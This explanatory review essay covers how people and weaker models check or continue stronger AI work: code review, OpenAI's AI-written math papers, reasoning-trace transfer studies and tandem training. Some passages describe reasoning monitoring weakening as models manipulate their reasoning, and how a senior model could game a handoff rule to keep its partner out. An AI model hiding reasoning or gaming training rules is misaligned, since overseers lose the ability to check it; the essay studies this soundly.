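Reviewers don't seem to have reviewed AI-written code less thoroughly than other code. A study by He and colleagues found that, after the mandate, pull requests labelled as AI-written were as likely as others to get a human review. They received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from the first human review to completion, after adjusting for author, month and size. The thinner review therefore seems to come mainly from the volume.

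The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow AI-written changes with bug fixes than with new features. These results suggest that quality did not suddenly collapse, but both measures miss defects that nobody has noticed yet and code that will be hard to maintain. The company was also an enthusiastic adopter with unlimited tool budgets, and its developers chose how much to use AI. Most of its reviewers could presumably have written the code themselves, so they were probably limited more by time than by ability.

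A larger share of the accepted work can be wrong when the AI produces more than the checker has time to read. Suppose the AI in the earlier example now produces 3,000 solutions, still 90% right, but the checker has time for only 1,000 and accepts the other 2,000 unread. Then 240 of the 2,895 accepted solutions are wrong. That is 8.3%, almost twice the share in the earlier example, even though the AI and the checker are as accurate as before.

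Evidence from other projects is mixed on how much effort it takes to review each AI-written change. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code, whereas He and colleagues found no increase. The paper also cites research in which many AI-generated pull requests received no review.

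Delegating the review to AI may not relieve people much either. Developers surveyed for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) said AI reviews improved quality and speed, but those who used them did not report less difficulty keeping up. That could be because overloaded developers are most likely to adopt such tools. The software company StrongDM has gone further and forbids human review of code in its instructions to its agents.

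### The 722 manuscripts

Mathematicians had more work to check, and it arrived more suddenly, on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI published 722 manuscripts that an unreleased model had largely produced. They covered 372 groups of results, many on problems that had been open for years. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. An independent panel of mathematicians advised on the release but did not endorse the findings.

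In late November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that about 42% of the main results had a formal proof in Lean. Human readers have to check the rest, at least until someone formalises them.

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and the other two relied on it. The company also revised 14 others to fix problems with proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations, according to Retraction Watch, as cited in Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. Accounts differ on who found the errors. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* relays OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found them, while Infobae credits outside experts with finding the error behind the withdrawals. The 17 manuscripts make up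 2.4% of the release, but the share with problems could be higher because proofs that no one has read closely may also contain errors.

Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. The writing also makes checking harder. A senior mathematician who tried to read the manuscript on one of his favourite problems found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away, according to a colleague's account in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026). The quality varies, though. The mathematician Hector Pasten told reporters that the manuscripts he looked at cited other people's work better.

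Experts have made the most progress with an AI result about the Riemann zeta function, which is closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. The Riemann hypothesis states that all the function's non-trivial zeros have real part exactly 1/2. One OpenAI manuscript claims that none has a real part above 7/8, and a second claims the weaker bound of 11/12. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reported in October that human experts had worked through this proof, but not other recent AI proofs.

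Alexander Dunn of Georgia Tech said he believed the 11/12 manuscript was correct, although he and others were still reviewing it. The newsletter *A Quasi-Riemann Is Not the Riemann* (kwnorton, 2026) adds that people had edited the manuscript for readability and that it drew on techniques Dunn had helped develop. Both probably made it easier to check. If so, this case is weak evidence of how quickly experts will check the hundreds of manuscripts that nobody has edited.

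In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had used Claude to prove the full Riemann hypothesis. According to 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), researchers have since verified the proof. If the proof is correct, the bounds of 7/8 and 11/12 are also true, whether or not the arguments in OpenAI's manuscripts are sound.

Another prominent result, a special case of the Hodge conjecture, was still unverified in late November. According to 72news.ru, the number theorist Dongryul Kim told the *Financial Times* that the result had spared him some technical difficulties in his own work and that he didn't know whether anyone understood the proof. Researchers can build on such a result before anyone has checked it, and an error would then affect their work too.

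Formal proofs avoid much of this, but people must still check that the formal version matches the written one. OpenAI's solution to a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid motion, came out with a Lean proof a month before the manuscripts. *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge then showed that the Lean proof did not correspond to the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution. The computer's check therefore supports the result but doesn't guarantee that the argument in the paper is correct.

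In a later case, a committee of five physicists judged a proof mainly by its formal statement. OpenAI had announced that a model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics. The committee checked that the statement in about a million lines of Lean code matched the problem, and said on 10 November that it was satisfied. Its members said "we do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written proof, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. This check may be enough for physicists who only need the theorem, but not for anyone who hopes to adapt the argument to the unsolved half of the problem, which concerns the masses of particles.

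## Is a stronger model's reasoning harder for a weaker one to use?

Someone who has to continue a model's unfinished work must be able to use its reasoning. They can't rely on a computer's check, as the physicists who accepted the Yang–Mills proof could. The reasoning may get harder to use as models improve, because the training that makes them better at solving problems doesn't reward them for being clear.

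### Why correct answers are not enough

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards usually compares several solutions to the same problem, each scored 1 if right and 0 if wrong, and favours those above the group's average. If two solutions out of eight are right, both score 0.75 above the average of 0.25, even if one is clear and the other rambles. Jiao and colleagues show a rambling trace from a competition problem, in which a model repeatedly guesses a value before finding that the value cancels out.

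Training a model only for correct answers will reinforce an odd way of writing if it helps the model reach them, though it doesn't push models towards obscurity in general. Models first learn to write from human text, and the training often includes a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Even so, an early version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 became less readable and began mixing languages unprompted. Kirchner and colleagues found that people got worse at checking a model's solutions after it had been trained for correctness alone.

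Jiao and colleagues suggest that models may reason well partly because they write in a private way. They cite analyses that trace some of the gains from training to the words where the trained model differs most from the original. This evidence is suggestive, but these differences need not make the text hard to read, since they could include writing "let me check that" more often.

Developers could reward models directly for clear reasoning, but this might teach a model to write a tidy account that differs from how it reached the answer. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) writes that the company has tried not to grade its models' reasoning, so that training gives them no direct incentive to hide bad intentions there.

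### How to measure the help a trace gives

Roytburg and colleagues tested whether weaker models can use this kind of reasoning. They had 12 open models attempt 5,000 competition mathematics problems, 448 graduate-level science questions and 1,585 logic puzzles from law school admission tests, which produced 84,396 reasoning traces. The weak models were Phi-3-Mini and Llama-3.2-1B, neither of which had explicit training in writing out its reasoning. For traces that led to a correct answer, the procedure was as follows:

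1. The researchers cut the trace after the third sentence, the sixth, the ninth and so on, up to the full trace.
2. They gave a weak model the problem and the text up to the cut, formatted as if the weak model had written it.
3. The weak model wrote up to 1,024 more tokens (words or parts of words). If it gave no recognisable answer, the researchers added "The answer is" and had it fill in the rest.
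4. They marked the answer right or wrong and sorted the results into 50 bins, according to whether the weak model had seen up to 2% of the trace, 2% to 4%, and so on.
5. They averaged over the bins, the traces and the two weak models.

Transfer utility is the mean of μ(2), μ(4), …, μ(100), where μ(x) is the share of the weak model's answers that are correct after it reads x% of the trace. The average excludes μ(0), the weak model's score with no trace.

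A second measure is how evenly the weak model's first correct answers are spread along the trace. It is the entropy, across traces, of the bin in which the weak model first answered correctly, and it ranges from 0% if that is always the same bin to 100% if all 50 bins are equally common. If half the first successes came after 20% of the trace and half after 80%, the score would be about 18%. Models that wrote longer traces tended to score lower (the correlation with length was −0.91), although their traces tended to help more overall.

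### Do more accurate models help less?

Roytburg and colleagues conclude that the most accurate models and those with the most efficient traces rank lowest for transfer utility. Across the 36 combinations of model and dataset, accuracy and transfer utility had a rank correlation of −0.39, on a scale from −1 to 1.

The table gives each model's averages over the three datasets. The last column leaves out every cut at which the text already contained the answer.

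| Model | Accuracy | Transfer utility | Transfer utility before the answer appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81% | 43.0% | 38.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 76% | 43.6% | 39.1% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70% | 61.2% | 44.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 56.9% | 52.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | 68% | 43.3% | 42.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 64% | 47.8% | 45.7% |
| Magistral-Small | 62% | 41.8% | 40.7% |
| OpenReasoning-32B | 58% | 60.3% | 57.9% |
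| Qwen3-8B | 57% | 48.0% | 45.3% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 53% | 44.0% | 41.9% |
| QwQ-32B | 51% | 52.5% | 50.1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 49% | 45.1% | 43.6% |

GPT-OSS-120B fits the conclusion that a stronger model's reasoning is harder for a weaker one to use, since it ranks first in accuracy and 11th in transfer utility. But Kimi-K2-Thinking ranks third in accuracy and first in transfer utility, and DeepSeek-R1 ranks fourth in accuracy and third in transfer utility. Magistral-Small, which helped least, has middling accuracy.

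The correlation of −0.39 comes partly from pooling the datasets. The models were most accurate on mathematics, where transfer utility was lowest, and least accurate on science, where it was highest. Ranking the 12 models within each dataset gives weaker correlations of −0.25 for mathematics, −0.13 for science and −0.06 for logic. With so few models, none of these correlations is distinguishable from zero. Ranking the models by their averages in the table gives −0.17, and leaving out the two GPT-OSS models changes that to +0.27.

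The narrow 95% interval published for the pooled figure, −0.42 to −0.36, comes from resampling traces by the same 12 models, so it doesn't measure how much the result might change with 12 different models.

It is also unclear whether the researchers used only the problems that all 12 models had solved or, for each model, all the problems it had solved. They describe both, but their count of 49,991 correct mathematics traces fits the second. If they did use the second method, the more accurate models' traces were tested on harder problems. GPT-OSS-120B solved 70% of the science questions and OpenReasoning-32B only 29%, so GPT-OSS-120B's average would include many questions that OpenReasoning-32B's leaves out. A weak model would probably do worse on those questions however clear the reasoning was, and this alone could produce a negative correlation.

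Accuracy was also an imperfect measure of ability, because each model had to stop after 8,192 tokens. OpenReasoning-32B averaged 6,816 tokens on the science questions, so it probably hit that limit on some of them.

The data therefore support the claim that a very accurate model can write reasoning that is of little use to a weaker one, but they don't establish that models generally become less helpful as they become more accurate.

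### Longer traces and leaked answers

GPT-OSS-120B may rank low simply because it writes little. It averaged 581 tokens per mathematics problem, compared with 2,164 for Kimi and 4,471 for OpenReasoning-32B. When the reasoning is cut halfway through, the weak model gets nearly four times as much text from Kimi as from GPT-OSS-120B. Across all models and datasets, the correlation between length and transfer utility was +0.68.

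Adjusting for length left the pooled correlation between accuracy and transfer utility almost unchanged, at −0.37. The adjusted ranking of models by transfer utility agreed fairly well with the original overall (0.73), but less well within mathematics (0.41) and science (0.44), so length could account for much of the difference between models in those subjects.

Adjusting for the length of a model's reasoning can't separate useful detail from padding. A model that writes out its intermediate steps will write more, and a weaker partner may need those steps.

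A trace can also help by giving away the answer. Roytburg and colleagues searched each trace for the first statement of the correct answer. In mathematics, it typically appeared 87% of the way through, but 16% of the traces gave it before the halfway point. When they excluded every cut made after the answer had appeared, the rankings stayed similar in mathematics and logic (correlations of 0.87 and 0.92 with the originals) but changed more in science (0.61). This doesn't rule out all copying, because the search missed about a quarter of the answers in a hand-checked sample of mathematics sentences.

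Kimi lost the most from this control, falling from first to sixth in mathematics, from second to ninth in science and from first to fourth in logic. It may often state an answer and then keep checking it, which would give a weak model many chances to copy the answer. With these cuts excluded, the researchers' conclusion fits the data better, because the two GPT-OSS models come last and Kimi is no longer a striking exception. The correlation between average accuracy and average transfer utility becomes −0.37, but it is close to zero without the GPT-OSS models.

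### Where helpful traces are easier to check

On mathematics, models with high transfer utility also wrote solutions that a weak model could check well. Phi-3-Mini solved only about 21% of the problems alone, but it checked reasoning traces for planted errors with a balanced accuracy of 87%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the shares of wrong and right traces judged correctly, and guessing gives 50%.

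Phi-3-Mini caught 77% of the errors planted in GPT-OSS-120B's mathematics traces but only 35% of the errors that model had made itself. It caught 73% of Kimi's own errors and 81% of DeepSeek-R1's. The models' own errors came from problems that most of the models had failed, so those problems were probably harder, but that doesn't explain why GPT-OSS-120B's errors were so much harder to catch than Kimi's.

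The benefit was more limited on logic puzzles with planted errors. Phi-3-Mini raised fewer false alarms when checking traces from models with higher transfer utility (a correlation of 0.82 with precision), but it did not catch a larger share of their errors (a correlation of −0.32 with the share caught).

On science questions, Phi-3-Mini caught 35% of GPT-OSS-20B's errors but only 2.5% of DeepSeek-R1's and none of Kimi's, even though correct traces from Kimi and DeepSeek-R1 were among the most helpful to continue. The link between this helpfulness (transfer utility) and missed errors was not significant after adjusting for length. A weak model may be more inclined to accept a long argument when it lacks the knowledge to check it. This would be dangerous for a partner who trusts an argument more because it is easy to follow.

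The checker also needs some ability of its own. When Llama-3.2-1B checked reasoning traces for planted mathematics errors, its balanced accuracy was 40%, which is worse than guessing. It caught fewer of the errors in traces from models with higher transfer utility.

### Is the weak model just solving the rest itself?

When a weak model finishes a half-written trace, its success may come partly from its own reasoning. Jiao and colleagues raised this possibility about their junior model. Any model that continues a trace has to do some reasoning, but the objection matters when the weak model would have succeeded without the trace or when it copied the answer.

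The most basic control is the weak model's unaided score. On mathematics, Phi-3-Mini scored about 21% alone and averaged 53% with partial traces. The 53% covers only problems that stronger models had solved, which were probably easier, so the two figures aren't fully comparable. Still, an increase this large suggests that Phi-3-Mini was using the traces.

*Reasoning that Travels* reports that weaker models scored well on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, when they could reason freely, even without any of the stronger model's reasoning trace. A good score on that exam is therefore weak evidence that a model can use another model's reasoning. On AIME competition mathematics and logic-grid puzzles, models that had to answer immediately did badly until they had seen most of the trace. They often did better with a partial trace when they could reason further, which suggests that they were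 building on it rather than extracting an answer.

*The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (2026) gives more direct evidence that traces extend what a weak model can do. It tested Qwen3-0.6B on partial traces from the much larger Qwen3-32B. With as little as 20% of a trace, the small model began to correctly answer questions it had previously got wrong. Traces from GPT-OSS-20B, which are rather different, also helped, though traces generally transferred better within a model family. Lucky retries of failed questions wouldn't alone explain these gains, because the small model's overall accuracy also rose.

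Roytburg and colleagues tested whether helpful traces work mainly by making their answers easy to copy. They gave the weak models traces that ended in a wrong answer. The models whose correct traces helped most tended to do the least damage when they were wrong, which is the opposite of what we would expect if the benefit came mainly from copying. The models' rankings on right and wrong traces correlated at 0.78 for mathematics, 0.81 for science and 0.64 for logic.

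But wrong traces were less useful, with transfer utility about 33 points lower on average. Part of this drop may be because the problems were harder, since the stronger model had failed them. When a weak model recovered, it may have used a sound beginning and avoided the later mistake, or it may have ignored the trace. The test is good evidence against pure copying, but it can't distinguish these two explanations.

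The rankings don't just reflect a quirk of very small models, because stronger successors gave similar ones. On 151 mathematics problems, the ranking with Llama-3.3-70B as the successor had a correlation of 0.92 with the ranking with Phi-3-Mini, although Llama's unaided accuracy was 53 points above the average of the two original weak models.

These controls make it likely that the weak models use what they read, but they don't show that the models understand it. A trace might help just by mentioning a method the weak model already knows, even if the model can't follow the rest. A stricter test would check how the model responds to good and bad steps. *Off-Trajectory Reasoning* (2025) proposes two such tests and applies them to 15 open models. One inserts misleading steps into a model's own correct reasoning to see whether the model recovers, and the other inserts guiding steps to see whether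 it can use them. A model that passed both would at least be doing more than continuing whatever text it was given.

### Traces that people find hard to read

Some reasoning traces may be difficult for any reader. Roytburg and colleagues report that Jose's *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025) used an AI judge to look for meaningless text. An AI judge can search many traces with little human effort, but its verdict doesn't show whether a person could still work from the text.

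In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) had people rate four types of reasoning trace for questions about which events overlapped in time: DeepSeek-R1's traces, summaries of those traces, explanations that another model wrote afterwards, and short traces that a program assembled from the relevant facts. For each type, 25 people read five examples and rated them on scales from 1 to 5.

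People rated DeepSeek-R1's own traces lowest for interpretability, at about 3.4 on average, compared with about 4.8 for the program's traces. They also found DeepSeek-R1's traces more mentally demanding (4.65 against 2.31). But when the researchers trained four smaller models on each type of trace, DeepSeek-R1's gave the highest accuracy in three of the four. The program's traces, which people liked best, were among the worst for training.

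The traces were clearly useful to models and unpleasant for people, but this is weak evidence that people couldn't use them. Participants only rated the traces and didn't have to continue or check anything. The questions took only one or two facts to answer, so a long trace may have been tiresome but still understandable. The models also learned from thousands of examples, which is different from continuing one unfinished solution.

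Ratings can also fail to show that a reader hasn't understood the reasoning. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025) tested understanding by showing people a model's reasoning up to a certain step and asking which of four earlier steps that step depended on. The correct choice was the one whose removal would have made the model write a different step. The paper concludes that people perceive the wrong story in such texts. A person who wants to change part of a model's solution needs to know which steps depend on that part, because those will change with it.

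### GPT-6 Astra's shorthand

Roytburg and colleagues' comparison leaves out the newest commercial models because their developers generally release only summaries of the reasoning. Some evidence about these models comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games in which the player must work out the rules. In one version of the test, a model can carry notes from one part of a game to the next. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that Astra invented a compact algebraic shorthand for these notes.

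One of Astra's plans reads "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1". The numbers 8 and 10 stand for mechanisms of different colours, and the plan lists changes to them in order. Another note, "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", records the player's position, that it is carrying nothing, and the direction it faces. ARC Prize had seen similar notes from other models, but found Astra's unusually precise and dense.

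Jiao and colleagues cite this shorthand as an example of reasoning that departs from ordinary language. It does, but someone who knew the game could probably learn the notation quickly, and might even prefer it to a page of prose. A reader would struggle without knowing what the colours or coordinates referred to. ARC Prize reports no test of whether a person or a weaker model could take over a game from the notes.

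Astra's best score was 62.7% with its notes alone, and 99.9% in a version of the test that also preserved its internal reasoning between requests, in a form that ARC Prize couldn't read. That version also handled long conversations differently, so the preserved reasoning may not account for the whole gain. But the difference could mean that the notes left out much of what Astra needed to continue. If so, a successor who received only the notes would lack it too.

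Pachocki writes that OpenAI's ability to rely on monitoring its models' written reasoning is "progressively diminishing", though he gives no figures. One reason is that reasoning now mixes with messages and tool use that OpenAI has to supervise, which weakens the separation it tried to keep. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without written reasoning. He doesn't list unreadable text as a reason. But even if the text stayed clear, the last change could make work harder for a weaker partner to take over, because the steps that partner needs might never be written down.

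## Can an AI be trained so that a weaker partner can take over?

To make a model's work easier to continue, West and colleagues propose giving a weaker partner some of the work during training and rewarding the stronger model when the joint result succeeds. They doubt that rewarding the model for meeting written criteria would work well, because what counts as intelligible varies between readers and is hard to define in advance. Researchers have developed this joint training in three papers, on chess (2024), school arithmetic (2025) and competition mathematics (2026).

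### Chess with a coin toss

Hamade and colleagues designed a game between two teams, each with a strong player and a weak one. Before every move, a fair coin flip determines which teammate makes it. Teammates can't consult each other, so a strong player who starts a complicated attack may have to leave the next move to a partner who doesn't understand it.

They also used "hand and brain", a chess variant that people also play. The brain names a type of piece, such as a knight, and the hand chooses a move with a piece of that type. Grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura has said that when he is the brain for a weaker hand, he often picks a move that isn't the best but suits his partner.

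The weak player was Maia, the program that imitates human players at roughly the 20th percentile. The standard strong player was Leela, an open-source program that learned by playing against itself and is stronger than any human. Hamade and colleagues built three alternatives to Leela that take the weak partner into account. The tree agent looks ahead but models every player as Maia. The attuned agent is Leela with extra training on games that teams of Leela and Maia played. The expector takes a few good moves, calculates how each would fare under every result of the next two coin tosses, and picks the one with the best average.

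Suppose one move gives the expector's side a 90% chance of winning if the strong player makes that side's next move, but 40% if the weak player does. A second move gives 75% and 65%. Leela would choose the first move because it plans as if it will make every later move itself. The expector would choose the second because its average is higher, at 70% instead of 65%.

Each new agent teamed up with Maia against a team of Leela and Maia, and most also played Leela alone at ordinary chess. In the table, a draw counts as half a win, so 50% is an even result. For two of the agents, Hamade and colleagues give two slightly different hand-and-brain scores, which the table shows as ranges.

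| Strong player | Coin-toss game | Hand and brain | Alone against Leela |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expector | 66.5% | 55–56.5% | 14% |
| Tree agent | 56.5% | 60% | 0.5% |
| Attuned agent | 55% | 55–56% | 12.5% (coin-toss version), 4.5% (hand-and-brain version) |
| Maia | 7.5% | 27.5% | 0% |

All three partner-aware agents beat Leela in team play but lost heavily to it when they played without partners. Their weakness did not make them better partners, since Maia, which is also weaker than Leela, did very badly in the same role.

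In the coin-toss game, the expector played slightly worse than Leela in exchange for better moves from its partner. Its own moves gave away 1.37 percentage points of winning chances on average, compared with 1.16 for Leela's. Its partner gave away 3.37 points per move, compared with 4.21 for Leela's partner.

### Helping a partner or trapping an opponent

These scores overstate how much the agents helped their partners, because a team could also win by luring the other team's weak player into mistakes. To separate the two effects, Hamade and colleagues altered the expector. One version looked only at the opponent's next move, so it could set traps but couldn't plan for its partner, and it scored 62.5%. The other version planned for its partner but assumed that Leela would always make the opponent's next move, so it had no reason to set traps for Maia. It scored 57%.

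Trapping alone raised the result to 12.5 points above even, and helping alone raised it to seven points above even. Someone who takes over an AI's proof has no weak opponent to trap, so the seven points are the better guide to what they could gain. That figure may be slightly low, though, because the helping version's assumption about the opponent was wrong about half the time.

The attuned agent is closest to the later work on language models because it learned from team games instead of calculating what its partner would do. Its advantage came from setting some traps and from steering the game, over many moves, towards positions where its partner made smaller mistakes than Leela's partner did. It did not help its partner's next move measurably more than Leela did.

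In hand and brain, the tree agent's choice of piece made its partner play slightly worse than Maia would have played with a free choice. The agent still had the best score, partly because opponents made larger mistakes after it had overruled its partner. A good team result therefore doesn't show that the strong player made the weak player's task easier.

The agents' results also depended on their partner. The expector designed for the usual Maia scored 66.5% with it, but 53% with a stronger version that imitates players at about the 83rd percentile, and the tree agent dropped from 56.5% to 41.5%. Agents designed for the stronger Maia beat Leela with either version as their partner, except that the tree agent only tied in the coin-toss game with the stronger one. Hamade and colleagues suggest that agents built for the weaker Maia took risks to set traps, which backfired when the opposing stronger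 Maia didn't fall for them.

An equally strong partner with a different style caused more trouble. Hamade and colleagues had designed the expector and the attuned agent for Maia, and both scored 44% when a weakened version of the chess program Stockfish replaced it. An AI that adapts to a small model could similarly fail to suit a person who solves just as many problems but in a different way.

The results were more encouraging for differences between individual players. Hamade and colleagues paired the expector with 23 programs that each imitated a particular person, but the expector planned for a generic player of similar rating. It clearly beat Leela with 18 of them, and its median score was 53.3%. A rough model of a partner may therefore be enough if it has the right style.

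All of these partners were programs, and Hamade and colleagues left tests with human players to future work. *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (Nargund, Caetano and colleagues, 2025) did test people playing hand and brain with an AI, but to study role switching. In that experiment, 21 members of a chess club teamed up with Maia and chose before each turn whether to be the hand or the brain. They mostly kept their role, and tended to make worse moves after switching. But Maia imitates a club player and doesn't adapt to its partner, so the experiment can't show whether a partner-aware AI would have helped them.

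### Writing a solution together

West and colleagues adapted the coin-toss game to language models as tandem training. A senior and a junior write one solution between them:

1. Both models receive the problem and the solution so far.
2. Each proposes the next token.
3. If the proposal of the model in control would start a new word, a fair coin decides which model takes control. Otherwise, control stays where it is.
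4. The proposal of whichever model is now in control joins the solution. Steps 1 to 4 repeat until the solution is complete.
5. An automatic check compares the final answer with the correct one.
6. Training makes the correct solutions more likely for the senior and discards the wrong ones. The junior never changes.

The senior can't predict when it will lose control, so it does best if the junior can continue from any point. West and colleagues compare this to dropout, a standard training technique that randomly switches off parts of a neural network so that the network doesn't depend on any one of them.

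They tested the method on GSM8K, a set of 8,792 school arithmetic problems that take two to eight steps. Both models were versions of Llama-2-7b, a small model from 2023. The senior had already trained on GSM8K's sample solutions and answered 39% of the test problems correctly. The junior, the general chat version, answered 24% correctly.

The senior had learned from the sample solutions to repeat the calculation in double angle brackets after an equals sign, as in "14 / 2 = «14/2=7»7". The junior didn't write this way, so the researchers could count the answers that contained the brackets to measure whether the senior adapted.

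Before tandem training, 99% of the senior's answers used the notation, but the share fell to zero within 20 updates. When the researchers ran the same training on solutions the senior wrote alone, the share stayed at 99%, so the change came from writing with the junior.

It is less clear why the senior dropped the brackets. They may have confused the junior and led to wrong answers, in which case the senior learned to avoid text its partner couldn't continue. But in the main experiments, step 6 also made the senior more likely to write the words that the *junior* had contributed to correct solutions, so the senior could have dropped the brackets by copying the junior's style, even if they had never caused a mistake. The control without a junior can't distinguish these explanations.

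The main tests also had the senior solve problems alone. They show that the senior's writing changed, but they don't measure how much more easily the junior could take over.

### The cost in accuracy

When the notation had disappeared, the senior's accuracy was 33%, down from 39% but still well above the junior's 24%. With more training, the senior's accuracy settled at around 30%.

Most of this loss probably didn't come from the junior, since accuracy also fell from 40% to 34% when the senior trained on its own solutions. West and colleagues suggest that the cause was their simple training method, which used only correct solutions. These come disproportionately from easy problems, so the senior gradually adapted to easy problems.

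They then trained the senior on wrong solutions too, making it less likely to write them, and counted the junior's words only a fifth as much as the senior's own. The notation still disappeared, and accuracy stayed at about 40%. Because the junior's words counted less, this result is somewhat better evidence that the senior was doing more than copying. The researchers chose the settings by how many problems the pair solved together, without looking at the notation. A developer who didn't know which habits would trouble a partner would have to choose the same way.

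The senior adapted its language too. When the junior wrote in German, French, Bulgarian or Serbian, the senior switched from English to the junior's language within 50 updates, or 80 for Bulgarian. In another experiment, the two models started in different languages, and neither had special training in arithmetic. Seniors often switched to English first, even when neither model had been using it. Mixed-language solutions seemed to confuse both models, and attempts that switched to English, the main language of Llama-2's training data, were more often correct.

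In these language experiments, a senior that started out more accurate than its junior tended to lose accuracy as it adopted the junior's language, though it never fell below the junior's level. The later fix for lost accuracy also helped here. A senior trained in arithmetic and paired with a French-speaking junior had dropped to between 22% and 24% accuracy, but stayed above 30% with the fix.

### How a model could keep control

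Jiao and colleagues applied tandem training to competition mathematics, where reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards produces longer reasoning. They started with two copies of Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small but much newer model. They trained one copy, the senior, on about 40,000 problems and left the other, the junior, unchanged.

Tandem training requires choosing how often control can change, and the senior could exploit a bad choice. For example, control might change only at the end of a sentence, when a coin toss decides which partner writes next. As the senior improves, solutions it writes mostly by itself are more often correct, so training rewards it for keeping the junior out. The senior could learn to write its whole solution as one sentence, so that no coin toss happens before it finishes. Tandem training would then amount to ordinary training.

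Switching at every token would prevent this, but tokens can be fragments of words, and two models switching mid-word would often produce nonsense. Jiao and colleagues therefore switched between words, as West and colleagues had. A model can hardly avoid starting new words and still write fluently, though it can avoid full stops fairly easily.

The program recognises a new word by the space before it, but a long mathematical formula may contain no spaces. A model could therefore keep control throughout a derivation by writing it as one unbroken formula. To prevent this, the program also tosses the coin after 32 tokens without a new word.

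This is mainly an argument about what a model could learn. Jiao and colleagues didn't train a senior with sentence-level switching to see whether it would exploit the rule. They do say they chose the limit of 32 because, in early runs, it stopped either model from monopolising the text.

They also removed the copying that makes West and colleagues' main result hard to interpret. For each joint solution, training minimises

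−Σ A · log p

where the sum runs over only the tokens that the senior wrote. Here p is the probability that the senior gave to a token, and A is positive if the solution scored above the average for that problem and negative if it scored below. Minimising the expression makes the senior's words more likely when A is positive and less likely when it is negative. The junior's words influence A, because they help determine whether the answer is right, but the senior never trains to reproduce them.

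As a result, the senior is sometimes penalized for the junior's mistakes. The senior might set up the right equation, but the junior then writes 7 × 8 = 54 and gets the wrong answer. Training then makes the senior's correct setup slightly less likely. Over many attempts, though, setups that leave the junior error-prone arithmetic will fail more often than those that leave it easy steps, so the senior can learn to produce setups with easier steps.

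### How well the pair did

In the main test, Jiao and colleagues had the senior and junior take turns, each writing one reasoning step at a time. They used four sets of competition and university-level problems and counted a problem as solved if at least one of four attempts was right. They also trained seniors in the ordinary way, with and without a penalty for departing from the junior's way of writing.

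The last column of the table gives the junior's average surprise at each token of the senior's solo reasoning. It would be zero if the junior always predicted the next token with certainty.

| Training | Senior alone | With junior | Handoff robustness | Junior's surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tandem | 54.85% | 54.74% | 99.8% | 0.118 |
| Ordinary | 55.56% | 52.40% | 94.3% | 0.129 |
| Ordinary, stopped early | 53.14% | 50.60% | 95.2% | 0.114 |
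| Ordinary, weak penalty | 55.24% | 52.09% | 94.3% | 0.131 |
| Ordinary, strong penalty | 50.15% | 49.15% | 98.0% | 0.114 |

The tandem senior's robustness is 54.74/54.85, or 99.8%, compared with 52.40/55.56, or 94.3%, for the ordinary senior. The two seniors did about equally well alone, so a poor solo score doesn't explain the tandem senior's higher percentage. With its junior, the tandem senior solved 2.3 percentage points more of the problems than the ordinary senior did.

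This gain is modest, and the evidence for it is decent but not overwhelming. A problem-by-problem comparison found a gain of 1.9 points (p = 0.010), but the test was one-sided, meaning it looked only for an improvement, and it left out the largest of the four problem sets. The uncertainty estimates also cover only the choice of problems, not how much the result would change if someone repeated the training.

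The advantage was smaller when handoffs were less regular. When a coin toss after each reasoning step replaced strict alternation, the pair with the tandem senior solved 58.1% with eight attempts per problem, compared with 56.5% for the pair with the ordinary senior. That 1.6-point difference is about half the difference under strict alternation with the same number of attempts.

The most natural alternative to tandem training is to penalize the senior for departing from the junior's habits, but a strong penalty reduced accuracy too much and a weak one did not improve handoffs. Jiao and colleagues point out that a penalty discourages every departure, including those that make the senior better. Tandem training allows a departure if the junior can still work with it. But the two penalties differed in strength by a factor of 100, and one in between might have worked better than either.

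Tandem training took 9.4 hours to reach its best version, compared with 7.8 hours for ordinary training. Each update took about twice as long because both models had to process every token, but the best version came after 120 updates instead of 200. If larger models also needed only about 20% more time, tandem training would be worthwhile for a developer who expected many handoffs.

Every pair in these tests used the junior from training, which was an earlier version of the senior. The senior therefore started with its partner's vocabulary and habits and only had to avoid drifting away from them, which is considerably easier than learning to work with an unfamiliar partner. The setup is also less like working with a human than the chess experiments were, because the junior in those experiments imitated people.

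### What changed in the senior's writing

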